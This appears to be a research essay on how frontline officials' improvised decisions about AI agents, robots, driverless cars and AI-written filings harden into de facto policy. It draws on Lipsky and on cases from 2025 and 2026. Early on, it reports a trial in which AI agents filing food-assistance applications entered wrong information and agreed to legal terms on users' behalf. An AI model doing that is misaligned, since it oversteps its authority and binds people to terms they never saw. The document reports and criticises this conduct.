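# How frontline officials' discretion becomes de facto policy for AI agents

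## Frontline discretion and the AI agents that now meet it

Frontline discretion is the freedom of employees who handle cases directly to choose among permissible decisions. Suppose a clerk in a county benefits office opens a food assistance application that an AI agent completed and submitted for a resident. The agent also ticked the box accepting the legal terms. The income figures look plausible. The clerk's manual covers applications from residents, relatives and authorised representatives, but not from software. She can process the form, return it, or set it aside until someone answers her email about it, and the resident's grocery money for the month depends on her choice.

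An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as filing, paying or booking, towards a goal that a person or organisation has set. The clerk is a frontline official, meaning a public or private employee who can admit, refuse or delay the cases that reach them. Police officers, train conductors, cabin crew and bank compliance officers are also frontline officials.

Software can already produce such a form. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, by Propel, a company that works on technology for people who receive benefits, describes a trial of the leading agent products on applications for SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. The agents found the right websites and started the applications, and at their best they uploaded documents and noticed discrepancies. They also entered wrong information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf. The federal government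 encourages states to use AI in running SNAP, but Propel says the states have no specific guidance on where agents fit in.

One clerk's answer about whether someone can claim food assistance through an AI agent settles little. But if every clerk in the building gives the same answer every week, that answer is in effect the county's policy, even though no legislature or agency head has considered the question.

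### Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucracy

In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) set out to explain why low-ranking staff such as police officers, teachers and lower-court judges have this kind of power. He defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals constantly with citizens, works with considerable independence, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) extended the account to welfare workers, public lawyers and health staff. He argued that street-level bureaucrats' decisions, routines and devices for coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". He attributed this to the conditions of the work, and thought most of the workers were trying to do a good job in some way.

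Frontline officials with heavy caseloads cannot do everything their duties require, so they take shortcuts, sorting people into types, handling some files first and neglecting others. A legal-aid lawyer of the 1970s might have 80 to 100 current clients and be working actively for about a dozen of them. An observer in one American court found that it disposed of 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. Hiring more staff helps less than one would expect, because demand for a free service grows to meet the supply and officials still have to ration it. Lipsky compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where every added lane drew in more drivers until the trip to New York took as long as before.

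When goals are vague, the official has to decide what the shortcuts should favour. Legislators who could not agree on questions such as whether welfare exists to support incomes or to reduce dependency often left them to the agency, and an official can defend quite different practices by citing either goal. Managers cannot settle the matter with statistics either. A police department can count arrests and a welfare office can count closed cases, but these counts do not measure whether each arrest or closure was right.

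Supervisors see little of the work and depend on the people who do it. More rules do not necessarily help supervisors. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could apply only the most basic ones consistently and had to choose among the rest.

In December 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule that took the choice of project away from its staff. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them went to the bottom of the waiting list. The plan failed, as staff who wanted to go on serving their traditional clients, the elderly white poor, found ways around it. They read the exceptions generously, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and mislaid other people's files, while managers of individual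 projects kept vacancies to themselves.

Once officials use a shortcut regularly, clients have no practical way to tell it from a rule. Lipsky imagined two legal-aid offices in the same city. One officially accepts only emergencies. The other accepts everyone, but its lawyers have informally agreed to work mainly on the neediest cases. The public gets the same result from both. Sometimes the agency makes the informal practice official. Some police departments, for example, began handing out spray caps for fire hydrants after their officers had ignored residents who opened them on hot days.

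The theory has limits, some of which Lipsky acknowledged. Politicians and senior administrators still set benefit levels and the main categories of eligibility, and some frontline jobs involve little discretion, such as his example of handling gun-permit applications. His evidence came from observation and from other people's studies of American public agencies, which can show that officials influence outcomes but is a poor guide to how much. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* also criticizes Lipsky for leaving out the discretion of senior managers, whose choices can add to the confusion and shortages that frontline staff face. If the clerk with the agent's application finds no entry for it in her manual, the reason may be that nobody thought of agents, or that a manager preferred not to put an answer in writing.

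### Discretion under a rule and discretion without one

In *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, Stephen Goldsmith and Yang (2024) adopt Lipsky's concept of discretion. In their account, officials have discretion when they still have a range of permissible choices while trying to solve a problem as their training and the rules intend. This covers two rather different situations.

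In one kind of discretion, a rule grants the choice. A judge can suspend a sentence or impose the maximum, for example, because a statute allows both. The statute specifies who decides and sets the outer limits, so a higher court can check the decision against them. The Boston exceptions were also of this kind because the rule provided for them, though staff stretched them.

In the other, the official has a choice because no rule addresses the case. Bernardo Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, discusses this situation in a chapter titled "When the Rules Run Out", on informal taxonomies and accountability among peers. The clerk's problem is also one of taxonomy, because she has to settle what the agent is before she can decide anything. If it is a tool, like a word processor, the resident is the applicant and the form is ordinary. If it is a representative, it needs an authorisation,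 and somebody has to answer for its mistakes.

Propel distinguishes three kinds of human helper in existing programmes: assisters, who explain and prepare forms without legal liability; preparers, who are liable for what they submit; and representatives, who act in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk. Because AI agents cannot incur liability under current US law, Propel concludes that they should start as assisters and never sign anything unless the user also sees the full text. The proposal is sensible, but it comes from a company that wants governments to admit agents, and it does not bind clerks. A clerk who has never seen it may just as reasonably treat the agent as an unauthorised representative and return the form.

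Software has been used as an applicant's representative before. In 2015 Intuit's TurboTax listed itself as the authorised representative on users' SNAP applications and faxed them to the states, which received forms containing only special characters and symbols. The federal Food and Nutrition Service had to issue emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the system down by 30 January.

Even without a rule about agents, the clerk must still follow eligibility law and meet any deadlines for a decision. Goldsmith and Yang reserve the term "abuse of discretion" for decisions that are unlawful, unethical or contrary to the purposes of the job, including those of an employee who resists a policy simply because they disagree with it. But neither the clerk nor someone reviewing her decision has any text that specifies which lawful answer is expected.

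### Cabin crew and compliance officers

Lipsky wrote about public employees, while cabin crew and most bank compliance officers work for companies. His reasoning gives some grounds for including them, because he tied his analysis to working conditions. He warned that it would fit badly even inside government where those conditions were absent, for instance in a legal-aid office that let its lawyers take only four or five cases at a time. By that standard, the job matters more than the employer. A flight attendant may have minutes to decide about an unfamiliar device in the cabin, far from head office, with a passenger who cannot switch airlines until the plane lands. A compliance officer works through a queue of flagged payments and has to stop suspicious money without delaying honest customers, and these goals conflict as clearly as any in a welfare office.

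Routines in private companies can also defeat a declared aim. In the late 1960s the American life-insurance industry promised to fund investment in black inner-city neighbourhoods. Its staff kept processing loan applications in the usual way, and according to Lipsky the money tended to go to the people who could already get credit most easily.

The extension is weak in other respects. A firm can learn from its profits and losses whether a practice works. Public agencies lack such a signal, which he considered central to the difficulty of governing them. Passengers can switch airlines, whereas a benefits claimant has only one office to apply to. Prices limit demand for what companies sell, so demand does not strain their staff in quite the same way, and managers outside the civil service can usually discipline staff more easily. A private improvisation will therefore probably not last as long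 wherever customers notice it and complain.

In bank compliance work, the market corrects excessive caution only weakly. Wrongly refusing a payment may lose the bank one customer's business, while allowing a payment it should have stopped may bring a heavy fine. Officers therefore have reason to make defensive decisions, which are safer for them even if second best for the bank or the client.

### Gatekeepers and users

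An official may act as a gatekeeper to an AI agent that represents someone outside the office, such as a claimant, passenger or account holder. The official may also use or supervise an agent that the office has brought in.

Gatekeeping is set to grow as governments prepare for people to use agents to reach public services. Australian officials expect this for key services, according to Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026). The UK government's press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes a plan for agents that fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments in national services as soon as 2027. So far, officials mostly see simpler uses of AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 recent surges in demand on government services that officials or reputable outside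 sources attributed to AI. In almost all of them, people had a language model write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were not yet evident, but the method may miss them because a form with short fixed fields looks the same whoever completes it. The paper counts ordinary chat assistants as agents. Under the narrower definition, which requires the system to take actions, most of its cases concern AI-written documents from human applicants.

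The strain on the official is much the same in both cases. Lipsky described how agencies that cannot charge for a service ration it partly through inconvenience, such as long forms and demands for documents. This rationing now fails because AI removes much of the inconvenience. Tom Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, adds that British services have quietly treated the effort of writing a claim as a rough sign of sincerity and need, often wrongly. Most of the dozens of public servants he talked to were turning to more staff or new friction, and most knew that this would not be enough. Schmitz and colleagues found an explicit government response in 56 per cent of their cases, usually a narrow or non-binding one, such as guidance on the use of AI. Non-binding guidance leaves the decision on each file to the official handling it.

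Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) describes a case in which frontline officials are the agent's users. A prototype agent in Riverside County, California, can search databases and benefit portals by itself and help caseworkers fill in applications for residents. The project found that frontline staff spend about half their time navigating such applications. A caseworker using the agent decides whether to accept its entries or override them, where an override is a departure from what a rule or an AI system recommends. If a different official receives the finished form, that official acts as a gatekeeper to the same agent.

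Goldsmith told the Harvard Kennedy School that frontline discretion "doesn't disappear. It moves", contrary to the older claim that software removes it. He says it moves in two directions: some goes up to supervisors, who can now compare whole teams, and some to the people who design the system. The rest stays with frontline staff, who judge context and exceptions. He advocates these tools, and his account is more a forecast and a prescription than a finding. Kate Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, is less comfortable with the change. She compares the AI system to a street-level bureaucrat, often an indifferent one, and worries that it makes the moral dispositions within an agency too uniform. One system could apply the same disposition to files that would otherwise go to a hundred clerks of varying patience and sympathy.

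A caseworker who uses the office's own agent normally has the employer's approval, a colleague to call when it fails, and perhaps some training. A gatekeeper dealing with someone else's agent may not know who built it or what instructions it received, and cannot adjust it. How often officials override their own software is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how they will treat someone else's.

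### When a pattern counts as de facto policy

De facto policy is a pattern of decisions that people can predict and rely on even though no authority has adopted it as a rule. Lipsky used "policy" more loosely, to mean the combined effect of frontline decisions. A stricter standard is more useful for AI agents because a practice involving them may be three weeks old and confined to a single desk. Under this standard, a pattern counts as de facto policy only if it repeats, people rely on it, and it is hard to reverse.

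Repetition means that the same kind of case gets the same answer on different days and from different officials. If one clerk accepts agent-filed forms and another in the same office returns them, they are following their own habits rather than an office policy. Case records can show whether answers are consistent if someone marks which applications came from an agent.

Other people's behavior shows whether they rely on an office's practice. Residents may hand their renewals to an agent because the last one went through, a developer may build for that county's portal, or an advice charity may tell its clients not to bother using an agent. Even a perfectly consistent practice fails this test if nobody has noticed it.

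The third test concerns entrenchment, the process by which habit, copying, investment or law makes a practice hard to change. Boston's tenant assignments clearly meet it, since they persisted despite a written rule backed by federal pressure. The hospitals of the US Veterans Administration are a harder case. Their rules barred outpatient treatment except for patients awaiting admission, and doctors apparently used the exception for many people they did not expect to admit. The administration then introduced a programme that allowed outpatient care. At one hospital, the programme took in 148 patients in its first five months, including 51 transferred directly from the pre-admission list, which fell from 122 to 73. The pretence was easy to give up once doctors had a lawful alternative, but the outpatient treatment continued.

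## Case reports from 2025 and 2026: robots on flights, driverless cars and AI-written filings

On 30 April 2026, handlers brought a humanoid robot named Bebop to Oakland airport for a Southwest Airlines flight to San Diego. Bebop is about four feet tall, weighs about 70 pounds and belongs to Elite Event Robotics, a Dallas company that rents out robots for events. According to Futurism, Southwest told the handlers that the robot was too heavy to check as luggage, so they bought it a seat.

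A human-like robot named Bebop boarded a Southwest flight without difficulty. Dorsey's *Meet Bebop* (2026) reports that only after it was strapped in did crew members ask what kind of batteries it had and want to see them. According to Dallas Express' *Southwest Airlines Bans Human-Like Robots After Dallas-Bound Flight* (2026), the crew first objected to its aisle seat, which broke the airline's policy on large carry-on items, and had it moved to a window seat. They then found that its lithium battery exceeded the airline's size limit, and Southwest confiscated the battery. The flight left about an hour late, with Bebop on board.

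The crew treated Bebop as a bulky object in the wrong seat with an oversized battery. Southwest already had rules for both problems, so the crew did not have to decide whether a robot can be a passenger. They did have discretion over the remedy, and they chose to fix both problems and let the robot fly rather than remove it from the plane.

Eleven days later a second Southwest crew carried a robot from Las Vegas to Dallas. The robot, Stewie, is 3.5 feet tall and belongs to The Robot Studio, another Dallas rental company. Its owner, Aaron Mehdizadeh, bought it the kind of ticket that travellers use for fragile or valuable items and had it fitted with a smaller battery. The Frommer's article *Southwest Airlines Bans Robots from Flights Following 'Stewie' Incident* (2026) quotes a company blog post in which he wrote that one employee at the security checkpoint gave him "a pretty hard time",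 but that things went smoothly after he explained everything and spoke to a supervisor. Stewie then walked onto the plane, and passengers took selfies with it during the flight.

Accounts differ on what this crew did. Tolomia (2026), in *Southwest Airlines is banning humanoid and animal-like robots from its flights*, writes that staff moved Stewie to a window seat and disconnected its battery. InnovationMap's *Major Texas-based airlines ground humanoid robots as passengers* gives the same account. These details match the Oakland flight so closely that the two incidents have probably become mixed up. Mehdizadeh wrote that Stewie "flew like a completely normal passenger", though he rents out robots and had a business interest in saying so. If he is right, the second crew simply accepted a robot that arrived with a smaller battery.

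### Southwest's ban

Southwest banned such robots within days. The airline's page, *Can I bring a robot onboard?*, gives the rule but no date. Southwest refuses to carry "human-like" and "animal-like" robots in the cabin or the hold, whatever their size or purpose. A robot counts as one of these if its design copies how a person or animal looks, moves or behaves. All other robots, including toys, must fit in a carry-on bag and meet the existing battery restrictions.

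News reports disagree about the second flight and about when the ban began. FOX 10 Phoenix's *No Fly Zone* reports that Stewie flew from Dallas to Las Vegas on 7 May and that the ban began the next day. Dallas Express gives the same flight date but reverses the route and puts the ban two days after the flight. The best evidence is Mehdizadeh's 12 May post on X, which Audacy's *Southwest Airlines bans human-like robots following flight to Dallas* reproduces. He wrote that his company had flown Stewie from Las Vegas to Dallas "yesterday". That puts the flight on 11 May, the date in Audacy's longer report, *Southwest Airlines bans human-like robots after Dallas passenger's flight*.

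Flight attendants probably learned of the ban on 12 or 13 May, two or three days before customers did. Mehdizadeh was already announcing in his post of 12 May that he had got robots banned. Audacy dates the companywide safety alert to 13 May, and NDTV dates the public announcement to 15 May. Even then, the rule did not appear to be in the contract that passengers accept when they buy a ticket, according to View from the Wing's *Passengers are now buying airline seats for humanoid robots*.

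Southwest denies that the flights caused the ban. A spokeswoman said that the policy was "not in response to any single incident" and continued several months of work on battery safety, InnovationMap reported. But Kurheg's *Another Day, Another Banned Item on Southwest Airlines* quotes Mehdizadeh as saying that an employee had leaked him urgent, mandatory training for every flight attendant, with a photograph of Stewie as an example of what to look for. The only source for this is Mehdizadeh. Both accounts could be true, since an airline already tightening its battery rules could have added robots that week because of the flights. The timing makes it hard to believe that the flights played no part.

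The crews' decisions made managers aware of the question but did not determine the rule they chose. In practice, the crews had arrived at something like "a robot may fly in a window seat if its battery is small enough or comes out". Head office adopted nearly the opposite policy, and banned robots from the baggage hold as well.

The crews' permission had not become de facto policy in the days before the ban either. Requests to fly robots had not been getting the same answer each time. Mehdizadeh wrote that his company and others had "tried and failed multiple times" to fly them, always because of the batteries. There were early signs of reliance, since he had paid for a custom battery pack built to just under the legal limit, and he wrote on his blog that this probably would not be Stewie's last flight. Elite Event Robotics was sending batteries to Chicago for Bebop's next booking. But the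 practice was easy to reverse, and Southwest ended it with one notice to staff and no obvious harm to itself.

### How the ban spread to other airlines

Delta banned human-like and animal-like robots on 18 June and United did so on 23 July, according to *Should airlines ban robots?* (Elliott, 2026). Delta describes its ban as temporary. By 29 July, CBS News had reported in *Airlines are banning humanoid robots from flights. Why?* that three major US airlines had quietly changed their policies. American followed on 17 August with a ban that covers purchased seats, overhead bins and checked baggage on its domestic, international and regional flights.

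American's case is the most revealing of the four because none of its own crews had faced the problem. In an internal memo that InnovationMap quotes, the airline told staff that there had been "no known events involving this type of robot" on its flights and that it had acted after reviewing the safety risks. So what two Southwest crews did in the spring may have helped to bring about American's rule. That rule resembles Southwest's but contains nothing like what the crews worked out. Neither the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nor the Department of Transportation had restricted robots when Elliott wrote, so the airlines could have set different rules, but they chose similar ones.

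### The battery reason and the objections to it

All four airlines cite lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and catch fire. Southwest has pointed to earlier battery fires on its aircraft, one of which forced an emergency landing in San Diego. Under the FAA guidance that Elliott summarises, passengers may carry batteries of up to 100 watt-hours without permission but need the airline's approval for those of 101 to 160 watt-hours. Larger batteries are banned from passenger planes, with some exceptions for mobility aids. A full-size humanoid robot normally needs far more power than a laptop.

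The obvious objection is that these battery limits already applied to robots. Mehdizadeh says Stewie used what was essentially a laptop battery, which held 94 watt-hours, under the 100 watt-hour threshold. Southwest would still refuse Stewie today, but it would accept a robot of another shape with the same battery if it fitted in a carry-on bag. Elliott argues that a safety rule is no longer about safety once it describes what a device is rather than what it might do. He would enforce the watt-hour limits strictly and drop the test of appearance. He also points out that United's internal guidance reportedly covers machines that mimic how people think and speak, which has nothing to do with fire.

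The airlines' rule about shape is easier to defend than their critics allow, because staff can apply it in seconds, even though it excludes some harmless machines. A gate agent can see at once that a machine has a face and legs, but cannot easily tell whether a custom-built battery pack inside it holds 94 watt-hours or 194. In Oakland, a crew took most of an hour to sort out one robot. Southwest's spokeswoman gave this kind of reason when she said the policy covers all similar devices "to eliminate confusion". Frommer's suspects another motive, that the airline wanted fewer promotional stunts on board.

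Delta's policy may conflict with federal disability law. Delta states that these robots are "not considered assistive devices". Federal law, as Elliott quotes it, defines an assistive device by what it does for a passenger with a disability, such as helping them to hear, see, communicate or move around. He gives the example of Paro, a robot seal used in dementia and palliative care, which is an animal-like robot under Delta's wording. A machine that guides a blind traveller might meet the federal definition whether or not it has a face, and an airline cannot change that definition through its own policy.

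The bans also leave gate agents more discretion than they appear to, because staff who in April had to decide what to do with a robot now have to decide what counts as one. Southwest and Delta both exempt toys that meet their size and battery conditions, and United reportedly exempts smaller ones, but Elliott found that nobody has formally defined a toy. Gate agents therefore have to decide, with a queue waiting, whether a robot dog from a supermarket is a toy and whether a therapy seal costing thousands of dollars is one. Under American's firmer memo, gate agents must refuse boarding to a passenger with a robot, and follow the procedures for undeclared dangerous goods if they discover one after check-in, but they still have to recognise the object as a prohibited kind of robot.

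It is also unclear how much this case concerns AI. According to TechSpot's *United and Delta join growing airline ban on humanoid and animal-like robots*, United defines a humanoid robot as an AI-driven or remote-controlled machine that mimics a person, so its ban covers machines with a human operator as well as autonomous ones. Reports of the two flights describe robots that walk, dance and tell jokes, but these abilities do not establish that either robot was pursuing a goal or choosing its own actions. Once seated, both were more like luggage than AI agents. The case is good evidence of how staff and managers respond to an unfamiliar machine, but weaker evidence of how they respond to an agent that files documents or makes payments or bookings.

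United has since made a rule about such agents. On 11 November 2026 it changed its contract of carriage to bar unauthorised AI agents from booking, changing or servicing tickets, and reserved the right to cancel any reservation that breaks the rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). United argued that such agents are a security risk and could violate federal rules, CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. It says passengers must make certain declarations at check-in themselves, not through software. Cross adds that United also has a commercial motive, as its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has openly said that it does not want a new intermediary between itself and its customers.

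This is a head-office rule about transactions that mostly take place online, with no employee watching. Frontline staff may become involved later, for instance if a passenger arrives with a ticket and the airline has not noticed that an AI agent booked it. The contract gives United the right to cancel such a booking, but this is not an instruction to desk staff to do so.

### Police and cars without drivers

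In late September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were on a drunk-driving patrol when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped the car and found nobody at the wheel. The department said on Facebook that the officers could not write a ticket because "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". The officers contacted Waymo about the error and let the car go.

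The officers had less discretion than the airline crews, because an officer's options for dealing with a driverless car's offence depend heavily on whether the ticket is issued to a person or a vehicle. In California a ticket for a moving violation goes to the driver, and there was none. A parking ticket goes to the vehicle, so a driverless car can easily get one. Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024.

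This may be why different police forces responded the same way without consulting each other. In April 2022, officers in San Francisco stopped a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, because its headlights were off. They too spoke to the company and issued no ticket. Because the police response was repeated, it looks more like de facto policy than anything the airline crews did. For several years, a company operating driverless cars in California could expect a traffic stop to end in a phone call. But the pattern came from a gap in the law that every officer ran into, so it isn't evidence that the police shared a view about how to treat robotaxis.

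California's legislature had already begun to fill the gap with Assembly Bill 1777. The governor signed it in September 2024, a year before the San Bruno stop, and it took effect in July 2026. The law lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the cars and can restrict or suspend a company's permit. The notice carries no automatic fine like the one a human driver would face.

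The law predates San Bruno's stop, which drew wide attention to the gap. Earlier robotaxi incidents, including cars that got in the way of firefighters, had already brought the subject to legislators. The new procedure built on what officers were already doing. They had been reporting faults informally to the company, and the statute gave them a form for those reports and added a regulator as a recipient. Southwest's head office, by contrast, rejected what its crews had done.

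The law also lets officers decide whether to issue a notice for a violation, just as they may let a human driver off with a warning. If some departments send a notice each time and others do not bother, the regulator will have a distorted picture of which companies' cars drive badly.

### An avatar before a New York court

On 26 March 2025 Jerome Dewald, representing himself in an employment dispute, was due to argue his appeal before five judges of the Appellate Division's First Department, a New York appeals court. He had permission to play a recorded video, which opened with a younger man in a shirt and sweater addressing the judges. Within seconds Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was counsel for the case. Dewald replied that he had generated the figure and that it was not a real person. She ordered the video turned off.

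The judge's stated reason was that Dewald had not told the court. She said it would have been nice to know when he made his application, and that she did not appreciate being misled. Dewald then argued the appeal himself, haltingly, and later sent the court an apology. He explained that he had expected the avatar to present his case without his usual mumbling and stumbling, and that he had first tried to make one that looked like him.

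Manzanet-Daniels had to rule on the spot, as a flight attendant does, but with far more authority. A presiding judge controls the conduct of a hearing, so she clearly had the power to stop the video. No rule covered whether a litigant may speak through a synthetic person, but she did not need to decide that, because the litigant had not disclosed the avatar and that was reason enough. Her decision therefore leaves open what would happen to a litigant who asks permission to use an avatar and says plainly what it is. Individual judges' orders on generative AI offer little help, since they mostly concern written filings.

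Five weeks later, on 1 May 2025, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, welcomed an AI-generated speaker at a sentencing. The family of Christopher Pelkey, who had been shot dead in a road-rage incident, played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed his killer, and Judge Todd Lang said he loved it. The likeness was introduced in the video as an AI recreation, and victims' relatives have wide latitude in how they address the court at sentencing, whereas oral argument on appeal is meant to let judges question an advocate. These differences could explain the opposite outcomes, but so could the two judges' temperaments, and two cases are too few to separate the explanations.

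News of the New York hearing spread well beyond the court. A lawyer or litigant who read about it might reasonably conclude that avatars are unwelcome in New York, although the judge decided only that she would not let anyone surprise her with one. A single ruling can influence behavior in this way without binding anybody.

### Claims and complaints written with AI

Officials who receive written claims and complaints seldom have such a clear moment of decision, because an AI-written file looks much like any other. It may be longer, more fluent and full of legal references, some of them false. Most of the surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues collected involve such files.

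A decision of Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, shows how an official can deal with a poor AI-assisted filing without any policy on AI. In 2025 Branden Deysel brought a claim over the end of his employment, which he had prepared using ChatGPT. He filed it 919 days after his employment ended, and the time limit was 21 days. Deputy President Tony Slevin warned of the danger of relying on AI for legal advice, but he dismissed the claim because it was late and lacked prospects of success, which would have defeated it even if Deysel had written it himself.

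An official who decides a filing on ordinary grounds does not have to guess who or what wrote it, which is hard to do reliably, and a person who needs help with writing is no worse off for having used software. But this takes time, because someone has to read the filing to see that it is weak. A caseworker with a hundred long complaints may start to look for quicker signs. Fluent prose, headings in a certain style or a suspicious number of citations can then become reasons to put a file at the bottom of the pile. Lipsky described this kind of shortcut, and the complainant would probably never learn of it.

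Oversight bodies have begun to offer advice. In August 2026 the Western Australian Ombudsman issued guidelines for agencies on complaints written with AI. An ombudsman usually makes recommendations, so each agency still has to decide how far to follow the guidelines, and each caseworker has to decide how to apply them to a particular complaint.

Southwest's head office made a decision after only two unusual flights, because each was conspicuous and the second spread widely on social media. AI-written complaints, by contrast, arrive one at a time at many desks, and managers notice them mainly as a growing backlog. By then, staff have been handling them for months in whatever way they found workable. Their habits have had more time to settle, and a manager who finally writes a rule may know little about the practices it replaces.

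### Decisions that never reach the news

All these incidents became public because someone had a reason to publicise them or they happened in front of an audience. Bebop and Stewie belong to companies that sell entertainment and benefit from attention. The San Bruno police publicised their own incident and included a joke. Dewald's avatar appeared in a courtroom with a camera running. A clerk who returns an AI agent's application, or a bank officer who holds a payment that an agent started, has no audience and usually has a duty of confidentiality.

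Mehdizadeh says airline staff had turned robots away several times before Stewie flew. Those refusals made no headlines. The press covered two flights on which robots were allowed to travel, so a reader who counted news stories would conclude that crews tended to say yes. If his account is right, staff may well have usually refused robots in the months before the ban, and Southwest's rule may have been closer to its staff's habits than the two famous flights suggest.

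Acceptances are even easier to miss than refusals. When an agent fills in a form correctly and the clerk processes it, neither the resident nor the office has anything to report, and the clerk may not know that an agent was involved. A refusal at least annoys someone, but the official can record it under an old heading, such as "incomplete", "signature missing" or "unusual account activity", and the applicant may try again by hand. Someone later searching the files for decisions about AI agents would not find that refusal.

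Case reports can therefore show what an official decided, on what grounds, and what followed, but not what share of officials would have decided the same way. Nobody has counted the robots that staff turned away at the check-in desk or the forms that clerks sent back without comment.

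## Earlier technologies: did improvised practice last once rules arrived?

Most practices around AI agents are too new for anyone to know whether they will last. Police facial recognition and office use of ChatGPT have a longer record. In both cases, staff started using the tool before their employers wrote rules for it.

A rule can copy a practice by allowing roughly what staff already do, trim it by adding conditions, or reverse it by forbidding it. California's notices for driverless cars came close to copying existing practice, while Southwest's ban on robots reversed it.

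The police officers and the child protection worker in these older cases were using a tool themselves, rather than deciding whether to accept someone else's. Neither tool was an AI agent in the narrow sense, since one returned matching photographs and the other returned text. The cases are therefore better evidence of how employers respond when staff adopt software on their own than of how offices will treat a claimant's agent.

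### Police officers and Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells software that compares a photograph of a face with billions of pictures it copied without permission from social media and other websites. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, any police officer could open a free trial without a supervisor's approval, even if their department had not bought the software. The trial usually allowed 30 days of unlimited searches. The company encouraged officers to test the software on friends and family.

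Improvised use therefore began when individual officers signed up, a decision thousands of people made separately. In 2021 BuzzFeed News reported, using search data from an unnamed source, that employees of 1,803 publicly funded agencies had used or tested Clearview by February 2020 and had run almost 340,000 searches. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. Of the agencies reporters contacted, 337 confirmed the use, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer.

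The denials are weak evidence, because another 69 agencies first denied any use and then discovered it. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up for such a tool on their own. He later found that a small number had, and that they had used it to investigate threats against dozens of schools. The search total exaggerates the effect on police work, since it includes trade-show demonstrations and officers looking up their colleagues.

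The practice spread partly by word of mouth. A crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried Clearview on a peer's recommendation and then learned that a detective in the same department already had it. An instructor at a Washington National Guard training centre registered without permission and built the software into a course open to federal, state, local and tribal officers. The company hoped that enthusiastic users like these would press their departments to pay for a subscription.

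Some officers were also vague about their use of the software. In November 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a counterpart in Gaines­ville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in written reports. The counterpart replied that he could keep it general and refer to "investigative techniques". If the file does not mention a search, the suspect cannot contest it and a police chief who reads the file will not learn of it.

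Federal agencies were not much better informed. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers seven federal law enforcement agencies that used four outside services in criminal investigations between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began using the services without requiring training in facial recognition. GAO found that the six with available data ran about 60,000 searches before they required it. That figure covers all four services, not just Clearview.

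One federal agency told GAO that its employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a way to track which outside systems its staff used.

Federal rules on facial recognition came slowly. GAO reported that by April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training. Three had policies or guidance on the technology that specifically addressed civil rights, according to Axios' *Feds need rules for using facial recognition tech* (2023). One of those three, the Secret Service, had largely stopped using it in April 2020. The other agencies used it for years with few conditions.

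States and cities acted faster, and they took different approaches. The decisions below are among those BuzzFeed News had recorded by April 2021, and some may have changed since.

| Body | Earlier use of Clearview | Decision | Effect on the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Staff in the attorney general's office tried it | Ban for the state's law enforcement agencies, January 2020 | Reversed |
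| Los Angeles police | More than 25 officers, nearly 475 searches | Ban on commercial facial recognition, November 2020 | Reversed |
| Alameda, California | Police ran nearly 550 searches | City ban on facial recognition, December 2019 | Reversed on paper, but searches went on until at least February 2020 |
| Utah | The Department of Public Safety tested it and declined to adopt it | Bill passed in early 2021, allowing searches only on written request and only for felonies or threats to life | Trimmed, with free trials forbidden to state agencies |
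| ICE | More than 8,000 searches | $224,000 contract, August 2020 | Kept |

ICE is the closest example of a copied practice, but a weak one. It appears to have had a contract with Clearview before early 2020, so the later deal extended an existing purchase more than it approved an improvised practice.

Utah's bill is more instructive because it let police keep using facial recognition but stopped officers from getting it without going through their superiors. Clearview had already restricted such access. After March 2020 it required a superior's approval for trials and an administrator to monitor use, and in 2021 it began requiring a case number for each search.

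In many departments the practice ended without a rule. The Wyoming Highway Patrol tried Clearview's software for about three weeks. In Leawood, the department's two users ran 50 searches before it decided not to buy the software. Police in Forest Park, Illinois, stopped when their trial expired, and a detective there recalled false matches. Officers elsewhere complained that the software did poorly with grainy surveillance footage, which is much of what police use. An improvised practice can end because the tool is not very useful, so counting rules would not capture every practice that ended.

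### A court report written with ChatGPT

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The report was meant to help the court decide whether a young child needed protection from parents facing charges over sexual offences. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator.

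The report praised the parents for providing "age-appropriate toys". One of these was a doll that, according to the same report, the father had used for sexual purposes. The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, on the day of a further hearing, a department lawyer noticed the strange language and poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted another. OVIC found that the errors did not change any decision about the child.

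The worker told the department that ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional, the kind of motive Lipsky would have expected. The worker also denied entering personal information. OVIC did not accept this, partly because colleagues described demonstrations in which the worker typed in clients' names.

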